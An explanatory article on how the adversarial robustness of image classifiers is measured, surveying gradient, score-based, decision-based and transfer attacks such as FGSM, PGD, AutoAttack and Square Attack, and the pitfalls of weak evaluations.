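# Measuring the adversarial robustness of image classifiers: attacks, gradient masking and the testing of claimed gains

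## What does it mean to measure a classifier's adversarial robustness?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of categories. Its adversarial robustness is the extent to which it still classifies images correctly after someone changes them slightly to cause an error. The subject took its present form when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make every network they studied misclassify images through changes a person can hardly see. They named the altered images adversarial examples. In one demonstration, AlexNet, then a leading network, labelled altered photographs of unrelated subjects "ostrich".

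Researchers measure adversarial robustness for several reasons. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) begins with security, since people who profit from a system's mistakes will try to cause them. An engineer may also want to know how badly a system can fail when nobody is attacking it, and a scientist may treat the gap in robustness between people and networks as a sign that the two recognise objects in different ways.

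### The classifier and its gradient

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1. The network passes them through layers of arithmetic governed by adjustable numbers called weights, and its last linear layer produces one score, called a logit, for each category. The category with the highest logit is the network's answer. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Slides from a University of Oslo (2021) course recommend that attackers work on the logits directly, and Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, explain that logits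 respond more linearly than probabilities to changes in the image.

The loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. For classification it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct category. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 90% and 4.6 if it is 1%. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights (how fast the loss changes as each weight changes) and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

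An attacker with a copy of the network can compute a different gradient, the one with respect to the image. For a CIFAR-10 image it consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value, and their signs show which way to push each value to make the loss rise. The attack is training turned round, as lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, make plain by setting out the two problems in the same notation:

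$$\text{training: } \min_{\theta} L(\theta, x, y) \qquad\qquad \text{attack: } \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here θ is the weights, *x* is the image, *y* is its correct category, δ is the change the attacker adds, and Δ is the set of allowed changes. Training adjusts the weights without changing the images, while the attack changes the image and keeps the weights fixed.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a simple model to explain how an invisible change to an image can affect a classifier. In this model, the score is a weighted sum of the *n* values in the image. If an attacker moves every value by the same small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the effects add up and the score changes by ε·*m*·*n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. With ε at 8/255 and 3,072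 values, the change is about 96 times the average weight, as much as switching 96 values of average weight from fully dark to fully bright. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them over short distances for the same reasoning to apply. An attack based on this argument made one network misread 89.4% of a set of handwritten digits.

### What the attacker may do

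Measuring robustness requires a threat model, a statement of the rules the attacker must follow. An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and the resulting "error" would mean nothing. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They insist on one even for work unrelated to security, because a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

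An attacker may aim for any wrong answer or for one in particular. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees at most its outputs. Researchers mostly assume the white-box case, following cryptography, where designers take it as given that the enemy knows how the system works.

Capabilities usually come down to a cap on the size of δ, and size needs a definition. According to *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), the two most widely studied are

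$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public benchmark, sets the L∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The attacker may therefore shift every colour value in the image at once by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, or about 3% of the range. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand categories, the benchmark allows 4/255. An ImageNet picture at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker can combine far more small changes than in a CIFAR-10 image.

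Their L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which permits quite different changes from the L∞ budget. An attacker could use all of it on a single colour value and move that value by half its range, which the L∞ rule forbids. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the image, each value can move by only about 2.3 steps, compared with 8 under the L∞ rule. A good score under one norm therefore doesn't establish robustness under the other, and two models tested at different budgets cannot be ranked against each other.

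*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, gives a good example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under L∞ changes of at most 0.031 (about 8/255), against an attacker with full white-box access. Anyone can try to refute this claim with an attack that follows its stated rules. An attack that breaks those rules may still be informative, but it doesn't refute the claim.

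### Robust accuracy and the one-sided test

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy asks for more. For a classifier *f* and *N* test images it is

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\varepsilon}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and the minimum takes the worst case. An image therefore counts only if the answer stays correct under every change within the budget.

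Nobody can compute this number by brute force. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take about 17 settings, which gives about 10^3780 candidate images for every original. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, and that exact methods do not scale to models of useful size. So researchers run an attack, which searches for one δ that causes a misclassification, and count the images on which the search fails.

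If an attack succeeds, it proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, since anyone can check the wrong answer. A failed attack is inconclusive, because there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or there may be thousands that the search missed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can lower the best known figure but never raise it.

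Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give figures that show the bound changing with the attack. They list results for four ImageNet models under an L∞ budget of 4/255, tested on the same 1,000 images, first with 100 steps of PGD, a standard gradient attack, and then with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

| Model | Clean accuracy | After PGD | After AutoAttack |
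|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

The models are the same in the last two columns, and only the search improved. Accuracy fell by a further 4.3 points for ResNet-101 but 1.6 for Swin-L, so the error in the weaker measurement varied between models. The last column is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better search could lower it further.

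These are mild cases. Uesato and colleagues re-tested PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images before classifying them, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 75% to below 10%. They also point out that a weak attack always makes a classifier look more robust than it is, and that testing more images doesn't correct this. In ordinary testing, accuracy on a random sample of clean images is as likely to be too high as too low, and a larger sample brings it closer to the truth.

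Some methods instead prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget around a given image. They give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but Croce and colleagues warn that this bound is often far below the true value, particularly for networks not trained with such proofs in mind. This is why most published figures are upper bounds.

A successful attack shows that a classifier is wrong only if the image's correct label has stayed the same, which the budget is supposed to ensure. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked this at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 relabelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the team's best classifier. Judging by their answers, 727 of the images no longer fitted their original labels. Excluding those images raised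 the classifier's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study was small and used in-house raters. Its classifier was also unusually robust, and attacks on robust models are the most likely to produce images that mislead people too. Still, the result suggests that 100% robust accuracy is not a sensible target at this budget.

### Random noise is a different test

Testing a classifier with random noise or blur measures something other than adversarial robustness. In the weighted-sum model above, an attacker lines up every small change with its weight, so the score moves in proportion to *n*. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and the score typically moves in proportion to the square root of *n*. For a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker's changes move the score roughly 55 times as far.

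In Szegedy and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes with about a sixteenth of the standard deviation left none. Random trials are also poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs one time in a billion.

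Benchmarks also score adversarial robustness and corruption robustness differently. RobustBench reports average accuracy over several types and severities of corruption, such as noise and blur, rather than accuracy on the worst one. A model that withstands every change within a budget will withstand noise within that budget, but visible blur often far exceeds it, so neither score can replace the other.

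Training on random noise also does little to protect a classifier against an attacker. In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, a digit network misread 89.4% of adversarial examples. After training with random noise, it still misread 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%, although the test used the same fast one-step attack as the training.

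### Training for robustness, directly or as a by-product

That last method is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form, one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack, which looks for the allowed change to an image that raises the network's loss the most. The outer part is training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss under this worst change low on average over the data. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of images, the program attacks the images using the network's current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked versions. This is slow. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the usual ten-step inner attack takes nine times as much computation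 as an ordinary training step.

Adversarial training also has the best record. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with it, and the attacks of Uesato and colleagues, which sharply reduced the accuracy of several other defences, did not do the same to this one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 models from the RobustBench rankings, with entries up to 2024, and lists 75.28% as the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The same model has 93.6% clean accuracy, against 99.5% for the best classifier without adversarial training, so robustness still comes with lower accuracy on ordinary images.

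An auxiliary task is a much less direct route. The designer gives the network a second job besides classification, such as estimating how far away things are, working out how far someone has rotated the picture, or predicting the activity that the image evoked in a brain. Both jobs share most of the layers, and each has its own output layer on top. Training then minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

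$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{main}}(\theta_{\text{shared}}, \theta_{\text{main}}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{aux}}(\theta_{\text{shared}}, \theta_{\text{aux}})$$

The number λ sets the weight of the auxiliary task's loss, and setting it to zero gives the ordinary classifier. Designers hope that layers shared by both tasks will learn features that are harder to disturb. Goodfellow and colleagues' version of adversarial training also used a weighted sum, half ordinary loss and half loss on attacked images, but its second term directly rewarded resistance to attack. An auxiliary loss alone involves no attacker, so unless the designer adds adversarial training, any robustness is a side effect, and only measurement can show whether it occurred.

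Here the one-sided test causes more trouble than it does for a single model. Write *M* for a model's measured robust accuracy, *T* for the true value and *g* for the gap between them, which is never negative. Comparing a model A with a model B that has the extra task gives

$$T_B - T_A = (M_B - M_A) - (g_B - g_A).$$

The reported gain is the first bracketed term. It equals the real gain only if the attack overestimates both models' robustness by the same amount, and the extra task may have changed the size of that overestimate. In Reznik and colleagues' figures, ViT-B/16 led ResNet-101 by 5.7 points under the weaker attack and 7.5 under the stronger one. The stronger attack could as easily have narrowed or reversed that lead.

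The organisers of RobustBench count more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness and say it remains unclear which methods work and which only lead to overestimates of robustness. Papers such as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) continue to propose alternatives to adversarial training. Uesato and colleagues asked whether the defences of 2018 had made models harder to fool in general or only harder to fool with the attack being used. The same question applies to every reported gain, whether it comes from an auxiliary task or anything else.

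## How do the main types of attack work?

A robust-accuracy figure doesn't count errors that its attack fails to find, so readers need to know how each attack searches. The attacker's access can range from the model's full weights to only a similar model. Some attacks try to maximize the loss within a fixed perturbation budget. Others look for the smallest change that causes an error, and the evaluator then checks whether that change fits the budget.

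### One signed step

Putting numbers into the weighted-sum model described earlier, which is a linear classifier, shows how small a successful step can be. Suppose there are two categories, and the margin (the score of the right category minus the score of the wrong one) is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and for one particular image the margin is 0.6. The classifier errs once the margin drops below zero. An attacker who moves every value by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the margin by

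$$3072 \times 0.02 \times \varepsilon = 61.44\,\varepsilon .$$

A step of about 0.0098, or 2.5/255, reduces the margin to zero, and a slightly larger step changes the predicted class. The usual L∞ budget of 8/255 is more than three times as large.

Random noise of the same size does almost nothing. If each value moves by an independent amount, uniform between −0.0098 and +0.0098, the margin changes by zero on average, with a standard deviation of

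$$0.02 \times \sqrt{3072} \times \frac{0.0098}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.006 .$$

The error lies 96 standard deviations away, so no feasible number of random trials would find it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes the same signed step on a neural network:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1, so every colour value moves by the full budget. The attacker then clips any value outside the valid range. FGSM requires the model's weights and takes one forward pass (running the network) and one backward pass (computing the gradient). On a linear classifier, no other L∞ change of the same size does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise the error rate of a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, with a large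 budget of a quarter of the pixel range.

FGSM uses the slope of the network only at the original image, but a deep network's slope changes from one image to another. Many networks consist of piecewise-linear units, so they are exactly linear within small regions of the space of images and change slope at the borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version typically lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more borders than a path in a random direction does. The linear argument therefore explains why a signed step is a good first guess, but the step is not necessarily the best available change. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, FGSM at 8/255 reduced accuracy to 56.1%, while 20 smaller steps reduced it to 45.8%.

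The gap between robustness to FGSM and robustness to a multi-step attack can be much wider. Mądry and colleagues also trained networks on FGSM examples with large perturbation budgets. The networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but had no robustness against the multi-step attack.

### Many small steps

That multi-step attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts from a random point within the budget around the original image and repeats

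$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed region. Under an L∞ budget, projection means clipping. If a colour value started at 100 and the budget is 8, a step that takes it from 107 to 109 is cut back to 108. Because the attacker recomputes the gradient after every step, the path can adjust to changes in the gradient that FGSM doesn't account for.

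Mądry and colleagues used 20 steps of 2/255 in their hardest test on CIFAR-10. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a small study on pictures of clothing, describes a typical current set-up of 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, with three random starts. With several starts, the evaluator counts an image as robust only if every run fails, so extra runs can find extra errors. On Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps, 90.4% after 20 such runs, and 89.3% when each of the 20 runs had 100 steps. The computation rises in proportion to the total number of steps, from 40 forward and backward passes per image to 2,000.

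PGD could still get stuck at a low peak, since the loss has many. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few images and found that the peaks lay far apart but had very similar heights. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher ones, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. Their evidence came from ordinary networks and networks trained against PGD, so it doesn't cover defences that distort the gradients. Later work also found that PGD can fail in practice even where the gradients are usable.

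Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, traced some of those failures to the fixed step size. With large steps the attack jumps around near a peak in the loss, and with very small ones it makes little progress. In their tests the loss usually levelled off after a few iterations, so running the attack for longer added little.

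Their replacement, Auto-PGD, sets the step size as it goes. The evaluator chooses only the number of iterations. The first step is twice the budget, large enough to cross the whole allowed region, and each update keeps some of the previous movement:

$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \eta^k\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^k))\big)$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\big)$$

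The program decides whether to halve the step size η at fixed checkpoints, which fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a run of 100. It halves η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if it did not halve η at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. The search therefore explores widely at first and is refining a single candidate by the end of the run.

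Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, giving every attack the same number of iterations. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the models on which it did worse had defences that mask gradients, and on those a constant, very large step worked best. Each iteration takes the same amount of computation as in PGD. Like PGD, Auto-PGD needs the model's weights and a gradient that points in a useful direction.

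### What the attacker maximises

The loss that trains a network is not necessarily the best one for attacking it. Write $z_i$ for the logit of category *i* and *y* for the correct category. Cross-entropy is

$$\mathrm{CE} = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the network grows more confident in the correct category. When that category's probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient rounds to zero and projected gradient descent (PGD) has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can produce this effect without changing the network's predicted categories.

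An alternative is the margin loss, often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner:

$$\mathrm{CW} = -z_y + \max_{i\ne y} z_i$$

The margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image, so raising it pushes the network towards a mistake. The loss depends on the scale of the logits, but when an attack uses only the sign of the gradient, this matters only in extreme cases, because multiplying a gradient by a positive constant doesn't change its signs.

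Croce and Hein removed the dependence on scale with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\mathrm{CW}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the margin loss just given, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The ratio doesn't change if a constant is added to every logit or if every logit is multiplied by a positive constant. The denominator also steers the search towards points where the runner-up is close to the correct category and the third is well behind, which is where the predicted category is about to change. The formula needs at least three categories.

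If a network with three categories gives the correct one a logit of 4 and the others 2 and 1, multiplying the logits by 100 affects the three losses very differently.

| Loss | Logits 4, 2, 1 | Logits 400, 200, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.17 | 0 after rounding |
| Margin (CW) | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −0.67 | −0.67 |

Over Croce and Hein's 43 models, average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. The best version of ordinary PGD gave 54.8%, 50.4% and 50.5% for the same losses. The choice of loss therefore mattered more on average than the rule for step sizes. The margin loss was sometimes up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better.

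No loss function works best in every case. Against Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, PGD reduced accuracy to 45.8% with cross-entropy loss but only to 46.8% with margin loss, even though the margin-loss attack ran for ten more steps.

Computing the loss from logits rather than probabilities also makes a large difference to how well an attack works. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried seven losses on a network for handwritten digits, using randomly chosen wrong answers as targets. The attack succeeded on every image with a margin computed from logits, but on only 44% with the same margin computed from probabilities. It also succeeded every time with cross-entropy, but the changes it found were about a quarter larger than with the logit margin.

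### Any wrong answer, or a particular one

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one that the attacker has chosen. To make PGD targeted, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen category and steps to lower it. For DLR, Croce and Hein give a separate formula with *t* as the target:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

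Making a classifier choose a particular wrong category is harder than causing any error. On an ImageNet network, Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 change of 0.32 to cause any wrong answer, 0.96 to reach a random target and 2.22 to reach the category with the lowest predicted probability. The difference is largest for FGSM, which on their CIFAR-10 network reached the easiest target for 99% of images, a random one for 51% and the hardest for 1%. A model may therefore seem to resist a targeted attack only because the target was hard to reach.

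Robust accuracy counts any wrong answer as an error, so the matching threat model is untargeted. Evaluators still use targeted attacks to search for these errors. An untargeted attack pushes the image toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and it may fail to reach that class even when another is within reach. Trying each wrong class in turn avoids this problem, and Carlini and Wagner describe the untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute. Croce and Hein use nine targets per image, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than one in a hundred on ImageNet, where covering them all would take 111 times as much computation.

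### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD try to change the network's prediction with a perturbation that stays within a fixed budget. Minimum-norm attacks instead estimate how far an image is from the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes.

For a linear classifier this distance has an exact formula, and *DeepFool* builds on it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a classifier with two categories whose score *f* changes sign at the boundary. If $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary is

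$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w, \qquad \text{with length } \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

In the linear example above, the length is 0.6 divided by 1.11, or 0.54. This is slightly more than the usual L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, so the classifier narrowly passes the L2 test on this image, even though it fails the standard L∞ test by a wide margin.

DeepFool treats a deep network as linear around the current image, estimates which category's boundary is nearest, moves the image to that boundary, and repeats until the classification changes. It then enlarges the total change by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image on a 2015 laptop. The optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues took over 50 seconds for changes of about the same size, and FGSM took 0.18 seconds for changes five times as large.

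DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest change that fools a classifier, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge. It moves toward the boundary nearest its current position without checking how far it has moved from the original image. When Carlini and Wagner ran it on their own CIFAR-10 network, it needed an average L2 change of 0.85, compared with 0.17 for their attack, so relying on DeepFool would have made the network look five times as robust.

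Carlini and Wagner's attack treats the size of the change and the error as two terms in one sum. For a target category *t*, it looks for the δ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by κ. When κ is zero, the target only needs the highest logit. The attacker writes the altered image as ½(tanh(*w*) + 1) and searches over *w*, which keeps pixel values within the valid range of 0 to 1. *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attack code, gives the untargeted version, which replaces the inner difference with the logit of the correct category minus the largest of the others.

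The constant *c* sets the weight of the term for causing an error relative to the term for the size of the change. If *c* is too small, the search stays near the original image and never causes an error, and if it is too large, the search goes straight to an error regardless of the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest *c* that works. Cross-entropy did badly in their comparison because its gradient averaged about one millionth near the original image and one half near the adversarial example, so no single *c* could balance the two terms along the whole path.

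The method is thorough and needs a lot of computation. In their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of *c* per image with 10,000 steps for each, a total of 200,000 gradient computations, although the search was usually close to its final result within 1,000 steps. The L∞ norm measures only the largest change, so minimising it directly would not reduce the others. Their L∞ version therefore penalises every change above a threshold, then lowers the threshold by a tenth and tries again until the attack fails.

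Croce and Hein (2019) proposed the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. FAB uses the same linear approximation of the decision boundary as DeepFool, but corrects DeepFool's tendency to drift away from the original image. At each iteration, it finds the points on the approximate boundary nearest to the current image and to the original, then moves to a weighted average of those two points. Whenever it finds an adversarial example, it steps a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues, which lets it move along the boundary towards the closest point. A short final search reduces any remaining excess distance from the original.

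FAB has no step size to tune, and rescaling the logits doesn't affect its result. A single run gives robust accuracy at every budget, because the evaluator can count how many images have a distance above each value of ε, whereas PGD needs a new run for each budget. Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, but the backward pass must supply a gradient for every rival category, which takes a lot of computation when there are a thousand of them. A targeted version, which considers one rival at a time, is therefore useful on problems with many categories. FAB still relies on gradients, so its results will also be misleading for a model whose gradients carry no information.

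### Searching with scores alone

Square Attack dispenses with gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, assume an attacker who can submit images and read the model's score for each category. The attacker tries to lower the margin, which *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) writes as

$$L = f_y(x_{\text{adv}}) - \max_{k\neq y} f_k(x_{\text{adv}}).$$

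At each turn the program picks a square patch at a random position, changes the colours inside it, and queries the model for new scores. It keeps the change if the margin has fallen and discards it otherwise. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule, according to *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022). The paper explains that the patches are square because many image networks process pictures through small square filters, which a solid patch disturbs more than scattered dots do. Every proposal uses nearly the full budget. This is sensible because the best change in the linear example also pushes every value to its limit.

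Square Attack searches without computing gradients, so masking the gradient has no effect on it. This makes it a valuable check even when the evaluator has the model's weights, and Andriushchenko and colleagues report that it sometimes outperforms gradient attacks. On ImageNet, it needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier L∞ method.

Square Attack searches at random, without using gradients. Within AutoAttack, Croce and Hein allow it 5,000 queries per image, compared with 100 iterations for each gradient run. It finds far fewer errors than the gradient attacks on models whose gradients are reliable. It also uses the model's class scores, so it stops working if the model's owner releases only the predicted label.

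### Searching with the answer alone

Decision-based attacks use only the model's predicted label. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts with an image that the model already gets wrong, however different it looks from the original, and moves it towards the original in small random steps. The attacker keeps a step only if the model still gets the image wrong. The image gradually moves along the decision boundary until it resembles the original.

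Most of the random steps go to waste. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that a good result may take hundreds of thousands of updates. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) cuts the number by estimating the direction of the gradient from the answers alone. From a misclassified image, each round has three stages:

1. A binary search along the line to the original image finds a point almost exactly on the boundary.
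2. The attacker samples *n* random directions $u_i$ around that point and asks for the model's answer at a small distance *r* in each. With φ = +1 for a wrong answer and −1 for a right one, the average
$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi(x + r u_i)\,u_i$$
points roughly towards the region of errors.
3. The attacker takes a step that way, shortening it if the result is no longer misclassified, and starts the next round from there.

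*PopSkipJump* (2021) restates the settings. For a CIFAR-10 image, the sampling distance *r* is 1/3,072 of the current distance from the original, and the binary search needs about 18 queries to reach the required precision. The number of sampled directions grows with the square root of the round number, because the estimate must become more accurate as the image gets closer to the original. Some randomness in a classifier's answers can send such a precise search the wrong way, and *PopSkipJump* adapts the method to classifiers of this kind.

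*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that HopSkipJump found smaller changes than the Boundary Attack and succeeded more often. *ADBA* (2024) reduced the number of queries by not locating the boundary exactly. To compare two directions, the attacker tries both at the same distance, and if only one fools the model, that direction is better.

Decision-based attacks assume less than any other attacks that query the target model. They also don't use the model's gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop them. Their weakness is that they need many queries, because each one returns only a yes or no about a space with thousands of dimensions. When such an attack fails on a robust model, it most likely ran out of queries.

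### Borrowing another model's gradients

A transfer attack creates adversarial images without access to the target model. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, attacks it with full white-box access, and submits the resulting images to the target. This works because models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes. Carlini and Wagner recommend raising the confidence parameter κ in their attack so that the substitute misclassifies the images with high confidence, which makes the target more likely to misclassify them too.

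The substitute has to be trained in a similar way to the target. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Images made by running seven steps of PGD on an ordinarily trained copy reduced its accuracy only to 86.0%. Accuracy fell to 64.2% when the images were made on a second copy that was also adversarially trained, and to 50.0% when they were made on the network itself. An evaluator who had only the ordinarily trained copy would have concluded that the network was almost immune to attack.

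Transfer attacks sometimes succeed more often than attacks with direct access to the model. A digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples misclassified 17.9% of the FGSM examples made with its own gradients, and 19.6% of those made on a network without such training. An attacker with the weights could also use the transferred examples, so the 17.9% figure must understate the error rate such an attacker could cause.

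In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 14 black-box attacks on ImageNet models with an L∞ budget of 4/255 and measured the share of images on which each attack changed the model's answer. LGV, a transfer attack that draws on many slight variants of its substitute model, changed an ordinary ResNet-50's answer on about 90% of images, but transfer worked poorly against adversarially trained models. SignFlip in the table is a decision-based attack.

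| Attack | What the attacker sees | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Weights and scores | 43.84% | 25.98% |
| Square Attack | Scores | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| SignFlip | Final answers | 4.29% | 1.65% |
| LGV | A substitute model | 2.92% | 1.03% |

LGV was the most successful of the ten pure transfer attacks on this ResNet-50, and the other nine changed 1% to 3% of its answers. More iterations made little difference. The model certainly makes errors that these attacks didn't find, because AutoAttack found them on the same kind of images within the same budget. High accuracy under transfer attacks alone is therefore very weak evidence that a defence works.

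Those substitutes had ordinary training. When Djilani and colleagues switched to robust substitutes, success against robust targets rose by more than six percentage points on average. The success rate of BASES, which combines several substitutes and adjusts their weights using the target's responses, rose from 1.26% to 12.55% against Swin-L. Part of that increase may be because the new substitutes included Swin-B, a smaller model from the same team as Swin-L with the same kind of training. Against an ordinary target, the switch reduced BASES's success rate from 81% to 18%. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained therefore has to try both kinds of substitute.

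Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that every learnable classification task has either a single attack that fools all defenders whose computing power is at most roughly the square root of the attacker's, or a defence that holds against all attackers with a similar disadvantage in computing power. The attacks need not stay close to an original image, and the theorem doesn't establish which case applies to a task like ImageNet.

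Transfer attacks can still expose a weakness that isn't apparent from a model's ranking. Djilani and colleagues tested a model that combines a robust network with an ordinary one and came second in the RobustBench ranking of ImageNet models under AutoAttack. Seven of the 14 black-box attacks fooled it more often than they fooled much lower-ranked models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from the ordinary network, which has much in common with the substitute models that attackers normally use.

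## How strong and how varied must the attacks be?

Two evaluators can report very different accuracies "under PGD" for the same model, because each must choose the number of steps, the step size, the number of random starts, the loss and the target. A poor choice of any one of these can make the model look more robust than it is.

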